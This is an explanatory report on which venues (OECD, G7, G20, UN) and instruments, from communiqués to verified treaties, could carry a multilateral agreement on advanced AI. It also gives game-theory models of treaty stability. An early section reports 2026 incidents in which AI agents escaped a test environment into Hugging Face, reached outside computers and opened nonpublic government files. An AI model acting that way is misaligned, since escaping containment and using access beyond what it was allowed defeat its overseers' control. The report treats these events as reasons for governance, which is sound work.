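# Choosing venues and instruments for a multilateral agreement on advanced AI

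## What a venue and an instrument are

A multilateral agreement on advanced AI is an agreement among several governments about the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems that companies build on them. Besides settling its content, the governments have to choose a venue and an instrument. The venue is the organisation, club or meeting in which they negotiate and adopt the text. The instrument is the form the text takes, which can be anything from a paragraph in a summit statement to a treaty with inspectors.

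Governments do not always choose a venue and an instrument at the same time. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), named the venue and the compact's goals but no legal form. Four days later Politico reported that few people knew what form the compact would take, according to Enikos in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

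### Why governments want an agreement

The general case for an international agreement on AI predates the present alarm. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even at home, because access to AI products crosses borders, and so do the effects of misuse and accidents. A state that supervises its own developers carefully is still exposed to the risks created by developers elsewhere. Competition adds to the problem, because a government that expects strategic gains from AI has a reason to regulate its frontier developers, the companies that make advanced AI, less strictly. Inconsistent national rules may also discourage developers from exporting, which gives a commercial reason for agreement.

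Then came the incidents of 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test at OpenAI and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, as the Hindustan Times recounts in *‘Significant loss of control’*. Anthropic reported that its own systems had reached outside computers after a configuration error, and Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened nonpublic files on a Medicare statistics portal, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

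Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory" (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). All the incidents that Biometric Update lists happened during testing, before the systems reached customers, and the Australian government's review found that the agent had seen no sensitive personal data. These incidents show that agents can get past the limits set on them, but how often this will happen and what harm it will do can only be forecast. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models (such bodies are generally called AI safety institutes), said in a letter that capabilities could outpace the ability to oversee them on the current course, though it was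 "highly uncertain" about this (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

In March, before the break-ins, Chatham House argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress on global rules might become politically feasible only in a crisis. The summer's events were at least a warning, and Burnham remarked on how quickly the subject had become prominent since he took office in July. Governments still disagree about both where to negotiate and what to negotiate.

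### Five features of a venue

The literature review *International AI Institutions* distinguishes formal organisations with a founding document, such as the World Trade Organization, from small treaty secretariats and informal groupings such as the G20 and the G7 (seven rich democracies). Five features matter most for an agreement on AI.

Membership comes first, because it determines which governments a text can reach without further diplomacy. China belongs to the G20 and the United Nations but not to the G7 or the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich market economies. Chatham House judged in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails but needs the United States and China on board. A smaller group that excluded China would spare Britain a hard negotiation with Beijing,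 but its agreement would not apply to China.

A venue's decision rule determines whether objectors can block a text. Under consensus, any member can veto a text, so an agreement can go no further than the most reluctant member will accept. Under majority voting, a text can pass without the states that matter most to its success. On 25 November 2026, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over objections from the United States and the European Union, as EconoTimes reported in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The sponsors won the vote without the support of the United States, which has jurisdiction over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

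A secretariat's permanent staff matter after a summit because they collect reports, chase late ones and keep track of what members promised. The G7 and G20 have no secretariat of their own, so the country that holds the presidency runs the year's work, and the next presidency may drop it.

A venue's speed depends on when it meets as well as on how readily its members agree. *International AI Institutions* notes that clubs such as the OECD, G7 and G20 can often set policy faster because their members already agree on much. But a club that could settle a text in weeks may have to wait for an annual leaders' meeting to adopt it. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the G20 summit of November 2027. At the UN, an informal plenary on 15 December 2026 is meant to build support for a dialogue in May 2027. Yet the UN's own scientific panel warns, in a report that UN India summarised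 in *AI explained*, that the opportunity for effective governance may not last long.

The last feature is whether companies take part. Frontier developers hold the models, test results and incident logs, so diplomats who exclude them lack information they need, but including them gives a say to the firms that the agreement is supposed to constrain. The OECD takes advice from businesses, unions and civil society on texts that governments then adopt. By contrast, no government negotiated the ten principles published by the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that convenes private discussions. The foundation published them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026 after confidential consultations with technology executives, as Eastern Eye described in *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI*.

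A new body could in theory have any features its founders wanted. *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for such a body. But it cautions that states have recently tended to extend existing norms or adapt existing institutions, and that American policy has shifted from treaties towards nonbinding agreements.

### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

Most international texts on AI are soft law, meaning commitments that guide conduct but create no legal duty. A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law. The table lists the forms from softest to hardest.

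| Instrument | What it is | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communiqué | A statement that closes a meeting and covers many subjects | Nobody in law; the governments present make a political promise | Criticism, if anyone notices |
| Declaration | A text on one subject that governments endorse by name | Nobody in law; the endorsing governments make a political promise | Criticism of a named government |
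| Recommendation | A formal act of an organisation that advises governments how to act | Nobody in law; governments that accept it promise their best efforts | Awkward questions in the organisation's committees and reviews |
| Voluntary code with reporting | A list of practices that companies choose to follow and report on | Nobody in law; the companies that sign up | A visible gap in the company's report, and bad publicity |
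| Technical standard | Detailed requirements against which an auditor can check a product or process | Nobody by itself; companies that adopt it, or whose contracts or national law demand it | Loss of a certificate, or liability under the contract or law |
| Framework convention | A treaty that sets general duties and leaves detail to later protocols or national law | States that ratify it | A breach of international law, which the parties usually handle by review and talks |
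| Treaty with verification | A treaty with precise duties and outside checks that each party keeps them | States that ratify it | A finding by inspectors, then whatever penalties the treaty provides |

The order reflects legal force, which can differ from practical effect. A technical standard that a national law makes compulsory may change a company's behaviour more than a convention full of general duties. On its own, a standard defines good practice, but others have to enforce it. Biometric Update describes an emerging division of labour in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements, governments enforce them and independent evaluators carry out checks.

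Recommendations show how widely soft law can spread. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), every OECD member and eight other states have accepted the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI, which makes them its "adherents". The equivalent recommendation from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, is backed by 193 countries. The paper concludes that being nonbinding has limited these texts' practical effect. That may well be right, but its evidence is the wording of 13 documents, which shows who owes what to whom, not how governments then behaved.

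International agreements, including treaties, mostly address governments, but private companies build advanced AI. A treaty reaches a company only through the law or policy of a state that has joined. The European Union is the major exception, since EU regulations such as the AI Act apply directly to firms that operate in the single market, but no global venue has the power to make such rules.

A state that has signed a treaty accepts it as binding by ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council member states, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. Eighteen months after it opened, Golpayegani and colleagues found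 no ratifications. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but does not count towards the three because it is not a member of the Council. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, but a Dutch government register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still showed no ratification by either in June 2026.

News reports use "ratify" loosely. The Associated Press, in *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, wrote that world leaders will "ratify" Burnham's agreement at the Manchester summit. Leaders at a summit can endorse a text, but there is nothing to ratify unless the text is a treaty.

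### Four aims that need different agreements

People who call for "an AI agreement" may mean any of four things, and an agreement that suits one can be useless for another.

Shared principles are the least demanding instrument. Governments state what they think AI should be like, but nobody has to disclose anything or stop doing anything. As worded, two of the four guardrails that Burnham proposed on 30 November read as principles. One is that AI does what people want and people can step in when it goes wrong. The other is that the public can be confident AI is a force for good. Such a text is useful because it can attract wide participation and give later negotiators wording to build on.

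Information and incident reporting is more demanding, because the parties have to agree on what counts as an incident, how soon a developer must report it, who receives the report and who may read it. Reporting rules are needed because AI firms have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. A US presidential task force has discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents. But a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended.

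Common testing means that independent experts examine models by agreed methods and that governments accept one another's results. It requires access to the models, skilled staff and some protection for trade secrets. Burnham's guardrail on independent checks falls under common testing, as does his offer to lend the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. The difficulty is partly scientific. In its letter, the institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, so negotiators who wrote a pass mark into an agreement today would be certifying something nobody yet knows how to measure.

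Limits on development, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model or a ban on systems that build their own successors without human involvement, are a different kind of bargain. Each party gives up something a rival could still pursue, so each will want verification, meaning checks by others that a party is keeping its promises. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* expects adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, though it acknowledges that the major powers could share an interest in safety and that control over inputs such as chips might make monitoring easier. Burnham's guardrails contain no explicit limit. The Ditchley principles call for international "red lines", particularly around biological weapons, but they are a nonbinding statement of principle.

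### One sentence in a communiqué and in a treaty

Burnham's core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". If the G20 leaders put those words in a communiqué, they would take on no legal obligations to one another. No parliament would have to vote, no regulator would gain a power, and a developer whose agents escaped the following week would have broken no new rule. Officials could still cite the sentence in budget arguments, and opposition parties could use it against a government that ignored it. "Control" could stay undefined, because nobody would have to apply the principle.

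If the same words appear in a treaty, every party owes the duty to every other party. Each must then ensure, usually by passing a law, that the companies on its territory comply. Officials have to decide whether control means the ability to shut a system down, to understand its decisions or to approve its actions in advance, and whether "always" covers a test that goes wrong. If one party let its developers run systems that nobody could stop, the others could demand that it end the breach and repair the harm. Under the general law of treaties, a sufficiently serious breach can also entitle them to suspend their own obligations.

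Because governments know all this before they sign, they would try to narrow the sentence, exempt their armed forces, attach reservations or stay out. The final version might well contain weaker promises than the communiqué. This is the tension between depth (how much an agreement changes what its parties would otherwise have done) and participation (which states join, and how many).

### What the evidence can show

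The evidence on venues and instruments is indirect, because nobody can negotiate the same AI agreement at both the UN and the G20 and compare the results. Each kind of evidence has different weaknesses.

Formal theory derives conclusions from assumptions about what states want. It can expose a bad general argument, such as the claim that a binding text must always achieve more than a voluntary one, but it can't establish which assumptions fit the United States or China. A venue's rules reliably show what it may do, but they are poor evidence of how its members will use those powers. A close case study, such as one of the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary code for AI developers, can trace how a text came about and what companies did next. Because it covers a single case, it can't separate the effects of the venue, the instrument and the political moment.

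Compliance scores are quantitative, but much of their data comes from what companies choose to publish about themselves, and a high score may only mean that the companies promised what they were already doing. States' conduct is better evidence of their intentions than their speeches, because a vote or a refusal to sign has some consequences for the state, though an election can reverse it. Anonymous briefings about a government's plans, like those behind the Politico analysis of the Manchester Compact, deserve less weight than either.

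Earlier agreements on other dangerous technologies show that states have sometimes accepted inspections and limits, but *International AI Institutions* warns that analogies with organisations from decades ago often understate how much global governance has changed since. In December 2026 the G20 presidency passes from the United States, which resists international regulation of AI, to the United Kingdom, which wants it. This is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because the chair changes while the membership and decision rule stay the same. The comparison is only half complete, however, because the British year has not begun.

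## What theory says about size and legal force

No court or police force can make a sovereign state join an agreement or keep to it. A lasting agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers staying to leaving, given how the others would react. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) presents two models of this problem. In one, the number of signatories, the terms of the treaty and the behaviour of outsiders all depend on one another. In the other, states face the same choice repeatedly and can renegotiate after a breach. In both models, a treaty does little better than no treaty when many countries share a resource. The reasoning extends beyond the environment to any case where one state's restraint benefits everyone. Restraint in advanced AI is plausibly such a case, since harm from accidents and misuse can cross borders.

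### Twenty equal states

A small example shows why large agreements are hard to sustain. The numbers in it and in all the variations below are illustrative, not estimates of anything about AI.

In a model with 20 states, each state chooses whether to comply with a restriction on its AI developers. A state that complies loses 10, but its compliance gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 3. A state that complies alone therefore has a net loss of 7. If all 20 comply, each gains 60 and loses 10, for a net gain of 50 per state and 1,000 in total.

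Suppose some of the states form a pact, and its members comply only while it leaves them better off than they would be with no pact.

| Members | Gain to each member | Gain to a member that leaves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 0 | The pact does not pay, so it never starts |
| 4 | 2 | 0, because the other three stop complying | Nobody leaves |
| 5 | 5 | 12, because the other four carry on | A member leaves |
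| 20 | 50 | 57, because the other 19 carry on | A member leaves |

Only the pact of four is stable. No outsider wants to join, since its gain would fall from 12 to 5. The total gain is 200, a fifth of what full compliance would bring, and most of it goes to the 16 states that do nothing.

If all 20 states signed, they could not hold the pact together by threatening to end it if anyone left, because the threat would not be credible. If a state believed the threat, it would stay to avoid losing 50. But after one departure the remaining 19 would still gain 47 each by carrying on, so ending the pact would hurt them. Barrett's repeated game excludes threats of this kind, because the members would want to renegotiate when the time came to carry them out.

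Higher stakes do not help either. If each state's restraint were worth 6 to every state instead of 3, two members would be enough to make a pact worthwhile for its members, and a third member would do better by leaving. Full compliance would then bring 2,200, but the stable two-member pact would bring only 220.

### Depth and enforcement

A pact can attract all 20 states if it requires little enough. Suppose each state loses only 2 by complying, and its compliance still benefits every state, itself included, by 3. Each state then gains 1 from its own compliance whatever the others do, so all 20 join and comply, but they would also have complied without the pact.

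Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, challenged a group of scholars they called the managerial school, who had found that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. The managerial school attributed breaches mainly to vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and recommended consultation, technical help and openness. Downs and colleagues accepted the compliance record but argued that it does not show enforcement is unnecessary. States choose which treaties to sign, and when enforcement is weak they may choose treaties that require little change in their behaviour.

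They supported the argument with a model of two states that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5%, the threat of suspending cooperation for two periods deters cheating. As the cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of ending cooperation permanently can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general relationship is that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

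Deeper agreements do not always need stronger enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that the large arms cuts around the end of the Cold War included little enforcement, though they doubt the cuts were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet system that would otherwise have built the weapons was disappearing. They also think that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. If research made it cheap to keep AI systems under control, governments would need much less enforcement to get the same restraint, but negotiators cannot schedule such a result.

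Downs and colleagues suggest that this may explain why many deep regimes are small. States that expect to keep the rules can exclude those that won't, and then set stricter rules for themselves. But on whether governments must choose between depth and wide membership, they write, "We do not know." Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, are more confident and treat the trade-off as a feature of all multilateral agreements. The more cautious position seems right, because the loss from keeping an agreement small depends on which states are in it.

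### Two states that matter most

States are far from equal in AI because a few of them host the frontier developers. Suppose each state still loses 10 by complying, but every state gains 9 from state A's restraint, 8 from state B's, and 0.5 from that of each of the other 18 states.

Neither A nor B will act alone, since A would spend 10 to receive 9 and B would spend 10 to receive 8. If both comply, each receives 17 and spends 10, for a net gain of 7. If either left, the other would stop complying and the leaver's net gain would fall to zero, so a pact between the two is stable. The other 18 can't replace them, because if all 18 complied without A and B, each would spend 10 to receive 9.

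The two-state pact produces a total gain of 320, of which the 18 outsiders get 306. The total would still be 320 if all 20 states complied, because each small state's restraint is worth 0.5 to each of the 20 states, or 10 in total, and the small state gives up 10 by complying.

A pact between A and a few friendly states is possible but fragile. A could form a group with three small states in which each member gains 0.5, while B gains 10.5 without doing anything. If one of the three left, the others would only break even.

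If AI resembles this example, with the United States and China as A and B, a venue that includes both matters more than one with many signatories. But the example treats the value of each state's restraint as fixed. If developers responded to limits in A and B by moving to a third country, that country's restraint would soon be worth much more than 0.5. A two-state pact might therefore need other states to join later, even if it could start without them.

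### What the examples leave out

Each state in these examples cares only about its own gain. A government that sees AI as a contest also cares about the gap between itself and its rival. If A is ahead and restraint would let B catch up, A may refuse even a pact that is worth 7 to it.

The examples also assume that everyone can see who complies. If A could cheat in secret while B complied, A would get 8 instead of 7 and B would lose 2. If B did the same, it would get 9 and A would lose 1. Neither side would openly leave the pact of two, because the other would then stop complying, but each has a reason to cheat if it thinks it can hide it. An agreement on limits therefore needs verification even when both parties want it.

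Side payments are also missing. Suppose that restraint cost B 20 instead of 10. B would receive only 17, so it would refuse and the pact would collapse. If each of the 18 small states paid B 1, B would gain 15 and each small state would still gain 16. The payment might take the form of market access or technology. But each small state would prefer the others to pay, so the original problem would recur on a smaller scale.

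The opposite approach is to penalize states that stay out. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance. Trade restrictions might do both, but he warned that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He preferred to split the problem into separate, linked agreements. An AI equivalent might put incident reporting in one agreement and limits on training in another, so that a state that rejected the limits could still report incidents.

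States have to settle an agreement's terms before they can enforce it, a step the examples leave out. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models cooperation as a bargain over terms followed by enforcement. Earlier theorists argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with one another for a long time, because they can punish cheating later. In Fearon's model, this expectation also makes them bargain harder, because they will have to live with the terms for longer. If he is right, a permanent treaty on AI gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms than a text that everyone expects to revise in two years.

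### How binding to make it

The calculations so far do not depend on whether the pact is a treaty or an informal agreement. Legal form matters only if it changes what the parties stand to gain or lose, for instance by making a breach more embarrassing or easier to prove. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) separates three things that people often conflate when they call an agreement "binding". Obligation is whether the parties are legally bound, precision is how clearly the rules define the required conduct, and delegation is how much authority the parties give to others to interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes.

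Each can vary without the others. The examples in the table below are theirs; the AI equivalents are suggestions.

| Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on intellectual property | A treaty limiting training, with a tribunal to rule on breaches |
| High | High | Low | US–Soviet arms control treaties | The same limits, with each side judging the other |
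| High | Low | Low | The 1985 ozone convention | A framework convention on AI |
| Low | High | Low | Technical standards | A detailed testing standard |
| Low | Low | Low | The Group of 7 | A leaders' communiqué |

The definition used by Abbott and colleagues covers an agreement's form but not its content or effects, so legal force and depth are separate choices. A government could sign a treaty that requires nothing new of it, or endorse a voluntary code that sets demanding standards for its companies. Abbott and colleagues do not claim that harder law is better, and they cite the argument that softer forms may suit parties with diverse interests best. A soft agreement can also be hardened later. Governments added a precise and binding protocol to the vague ozone convention two years after adopting it.

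Governments often choose informal agreements even on serious subjects. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis this way. He finds that states use informal agreements to avoid a formal and visible pledge, bypass obstacles to ratification, move quickly and quietly, and keep the freedom to change or renounce the deal. A treaty, by contrast, makes a promise more credible by staking the state's reputation on it.

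That difference affects which instrument suits which aim. Governments that want to exchange incident reports have little reason to fear betrayal and will want to revise the forms as they learn, so they lose little by keeping the agreement informal. With limits on training, each side's main worry is that the other will defect, so the freedom to back out makes the agreement less valuable to both. But how much a treaty reassures each side depends on the other's reputation. Lipson notes that a state already known for breaking its word risks little by pledging it again, and that its partners will want more than its signature.

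Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, observed that scholars had reached no consensus on soft law. The disagreement matters for AI because the same soft-law text might be a step towards a treaty or a way of avoiding one, and readers will rarely be able to tell which from its wording.

### Why states meet in informal bodies

Governments can make the venue informal as well as the text. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011) defines an informal body as a group of states that share an expectation about its purpose without a binding agreement and meet regularly without an independent secretariat. It gives the Group of Eight, the G7 when it included Russia, as a highly organised example. The group's summits followed well-rehearsed routines, but no legal agreement governed its procedures or bound its members to its decisions.

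Vabulas and Snidal distinguish two uses of informal bodies. When states are very unsure of the facts or of one another's preferences, an informal body gives them a low-risk place to find a common position, which formal organisations can then carry out. When states want speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weak enforcement, they may use an informal body instead of a formal one. Advanced AI gives governments reasons for both uses, since the facts are uncertain and the technology moves fast. However, an informal body with no staff is poorly suited to complex administration, and Vabulas and Snidal add that some states use informal bodies to block the creation of stronger ones. A government that proposes an informal body for AI may want a quick result, or may want to prevent a binding agreement.

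On this account, states choose informality because it suits the problem. *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger 2016) adds domestic politics and power to the explanation. Leaders may settle for an informal body because their legislature would not approve a formal one, or because negotiators want to keep their autonomy. When states disagree about how formal a body should be, power helps determine whose preference prevails. Cihon and colleagues recount that negotiators of the Paris climate agreement used few legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate, which fits Roger's explanation. An AI agreement might end up as soft law for the same reason, even if most of the negotiating governments wanted a treaty.

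### Forum shopping

A government that dislikes what a venue is likely to produce can try to change the venue's rules, take the issue elsewhere or found a new body. Changing the rules requires other members' agreement, and a new body needs money, staff and members, so moving to another existing venue is often easiest. Canada and France moved their proposed international panel on AI to the OECD after the G7 rejected it in 2019.

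Cihon and colleagues give several motives for forum shopping. A state may want more influence than it has in the natural venue, or it may choose a forum too weak to do anything because it faces pressure at home to act. States can also work in several organisations at once and play them off against one another. The United States has led most of the successful cases, because a powerful state can persuade others to follow it to the new venue. Weaker states and campaigners can also use forum shopping to challenge the status quo, as supporters of a landmine ban did when they left a slow-moving UN forum and wrote their own treaty.

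Companies also favor some forums over others. Leading AI firms sent representatives to the OECD's expert group but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority. Because governments need the developers' information, the firms' choice of forum gives them some influence over where governments negotiate.

Forum shopping can therefore save an agreement from a veto or make one ineffective. One way to tell which is happening is to check whether the states whose restraint matters most have moved to the new venue. In the example with A and B, the 18 small states gain nothing by leaving a deadlocked forum if both A and B stay.

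### One central body or several

Some scholars want to end this competition by creating a single international AI organisation. The alternative is a regime complex, in which several overlapping institutions govern the issue and none is in charge. Cihon and colleagues tested both ideas against the history of trade, environmental and other regimes.

Supporters of a central body point first to its potential influence. The WTO became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with its rules. A central AI body might similarly stop states from playing venues off against one another. Sceptics reply that the WTO had American support, and that its strength may simply have reflected American power. An AI body opposed by the leading states would have a broad mandate but little influence.

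A central body would also be cheaper to take part in. Small states and civil society groups can't afford to send experts to every meeting, and separate organisations end up hiring from the same small pool of specialists. But negotiations among many parties are slow. In 1947, it took 19 countries eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, it took 125 parties 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. The comparison exaggerates the effect of size, because the later round covered much more than tariffs. Cihon and colleagues nonetheless expect AI talks to be especially slow, because a few states have much larger stakes in the technology than the rest and companies know more about it than governments do.

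Defenders of a regime complex argue that several institutions can experiment and learn from one another, and that if one fails the others survive. The main objection is that institutions do not always coordinate. For decades the ozone treaty encouraged manufacturers to use substitutes that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, while climate negotiators were trying to reduce such emissions. Coordination can emerge without a central authority, as it did when separate trade agreements came together in the WTO, but that took decades.

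Supporters of a central body and supporters of several bodies both worry about capture by companies or powerful states. A central body gives lobbyists a single target, while several bodies favor whoever can afford to attend them all, which in AI means the largest companies and the richest governments.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because it would block better attempts. They expected fragmentation to persist and recommended monitoring whether the various bodies conflict, coordinate and fill gaps. Fragmentation has persisted, and the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe now all have their own AI texts or processes.

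The choice is also less stark because several institutions can divide the work. A body that only verified limits on the most capable models could have few members and a narrow mandate, while others handled principles, standards and incident reports. Its founders would still have to persuade the states that host frontier developers to let inspectors in, and changing the number of institutions would not make that easier.

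## The rules of the OECD, the G7 and the G20

The OECD, the G7 and the G20 have all worked on AI, but under different rules. The OECD has a founding treaty, the convention of 14 December 1960, which sets out who votes and what effect a vote has. The G7 and the G20 have only customs. Outsiders have to infer these from what the members do, and the members could change them at their next meeting.

### How the OECD adopts a text

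The OECD's governing body is its Council, in which each of the 38 members has one vote. Ambassadors usually represent their governments there, and ministers attend once a year. The EU takes part in the OECD's work but is not a member. The Council acts by mutual agreement, but a member can abstain instead of blocking a proposal. The text then applies only to the other members.

According to the guide to OECD legal acts in the current edition of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a Decision legally binds every member except those that abstained, whereas a Recommendation is soft law. States can also negotiate a treaty within the OECD. The OECD has produced about 460 legal instruments since 1961, and its Council uses Recommendations far more often than Decisions.

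Under these rules, the OECD Council could adopt a binding Decision that required members to make their frontier AI developers report serious incidents. If the United States objected, it could block the Decision, or abstain and let the other 37 members go ahead. If it abstained, it would have no duty to regulate OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. China is not a member, so the Decision would then bind neither of the two states whose restraint probably matters most.

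The Council chose a Recommendation for AI, and the drafting took a year. In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to set up an expert group. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, unions, civil society and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, in Paris, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Dubai. The committee turned their work into a draft and approved it in March 2019, and ministers adopted it in the Council on 22 May.

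Companies therefore helped to shape the text but had no vote on it. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) notes that the OECD has had a formal mechanism for outside groups since 2008. Their representatives take part in meetings, can read most documents and can argue with governments directly, so officials get technical knowledge while they can still change the draft.

The public sees less of the process. *The OECD's Role in International Law* (Salzman, 2011) describes the organisation's closed-door meetings as an important alternative to a UN system often viewed as politicised and dominated by developing countries. Privacy makes it easier for officials to concede a point. But most developing countries have no seat in the Council, and they may feel excluded from discussions that members regard as frank.

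### Who has accepted the Recommendation

In its Recommendation on AI, the OECD Council invites non-member states to become adherents, but only members voted on the wording that adherents accept. The Council also formally revised the principles in 2024. The OECD describes that update as the work of the adherents, which is true in a loose sense because non-members can take part in discussions.

Published counts of the adherents differ, mostly because they date from different years and treat the EU differently.

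| Date | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 42 countries: the 36 members of the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania | Slides by the OECD |
| July 2021 | 46 governments | The law firm White & Case's *AI Watch* |
| May 2024 | 47 adherents, including the EU | Announcement by the OECD (2024) |
| 2026 | 38 members and eight non-members | Golpayegani and colleagues |

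The best figure is 47 adherents, as of May 2024. The last two rows agree if the EU is the forty-seventh. For 2019, Brookings gives 44 countries, but the OECD gives 42.

The Recommendation has gained few adherents beyond the original 42, which did not include China. Colombia and Costa Rica have since become OECD members, so on these counts the total has grown by only four states and the EU, and all four states had joined by July 2021. An open invitation evidently does little by itself to widen participation, even when accepting it creates no legal duty.

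### Peer review and the reporting duty

The OECD usually follows up on a text through peer review. In a typical review, the secretariat and officials from other members study one country's policy, question its representatives in a committee and publish their findings. The committee cannot fine anyone. If a government changes course, it does so because its own officials find the criticism useful or because its opponents quote the report at home.

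The AI Recommendation has a weaker provision, which instructs the digital policy committee to report to the Council on how the adherents as a group are implementing it. The original text required the first report within five years and later ones "regularly thereafter". The 2024 revision requires the next report within five years, by May 2029, and later ones at least every ten years. The committee can discuss the break-ins of summer 2026 at any time, but it has no duty to assess the adherents' response before 2029.

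The first report, by the OECD (2024), concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation and that it remained fully relevant but needed updating. A committee of adherents' officials wrote the report, drawing partly on adherents' own views. It is good evidence that members still wanted the text, but an outside assessment would be stronger evidence of whether they had changed their policies because of it.

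Between reports, the OECD secretariat keeps a database where anyone can compare national AI policies. Governments update their own entries. The OECD also created a working party on AI governance in 2022.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and later moved it to the OECD. Canada promoted the idea around its G7 presidency in 2018, and France presented it to G7 leaders at Biarritz in 2019. (Brookings dates both presidencies a year too early.) Every G7 member except the United States supported the plan.

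The United States joined in 2020, partly to influence the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. According to Brookings, the founders renamed their project the Global Partnership on AI because the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel. Washington also favoured hosting it at the OECD and basing it on the OECD's AI principles. The partnership began with 15 members and had 29 by 2024, including India, Brazil and Senegal.

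Brookings attributes the troubles of the Global Partnership on AI to its structure, its funding and disagreement over its purpose. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran the working groups, so other members thought the two founders controlled the organisation. Governments find it almost impossible to give money to another government's centre, and the founders had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small or voluntary. Unstable funding led to high staff turnover. The experts thought their job was to recommend policy, but the American and several European governments wanted them to produce practical tools and leave policy to officials.

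In July 2024 the OECD announced that it would merge the partnership with its own work on AI. The merged body brought together the 38 OECD members and six other countries, with funding from regular dues as well as voluntary contributions. Two months after the announcement, Brookings predicted that the merger would solve the partnership's problems. The Montreal centre survived, and its report *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) still described the centre's role as supporting the partnership, with the aim of closing the gap between theory and practice.

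Brookings estimates that a new AI body would need at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. That estimate is based on the partnership's experience producing analysis and tools, and a body that tested advanced models or inspected data centres would cost far more. The partnership nearly doubled its membership in four years but did not bring in China, and American support depended partly on the hope of leaving China out.

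### How the G7 and G20 work

The G7 consists of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, and the EU attends its meetings. The G20 includes those seven countries and twelve others, among them China, Russia and India, as well as the EU and, since 2023, the African Union. In both groups the presidency passes to another member each year, and the country that holds it proposes the agenda, circulates drafts and invites guests.

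Leaders meet for a day or two, which is too short to write a text. Their personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate for months beforehand, while ministers and working groups handle particular subjects. By the time the leaders arrive, their officials have settled most of the wording and left them only the hardest disputes. Each government can refuse a sentence at any of these stages. If the government holding the presidency wants an ambitious text, it therefore needs to win over the other governments well before the summit.

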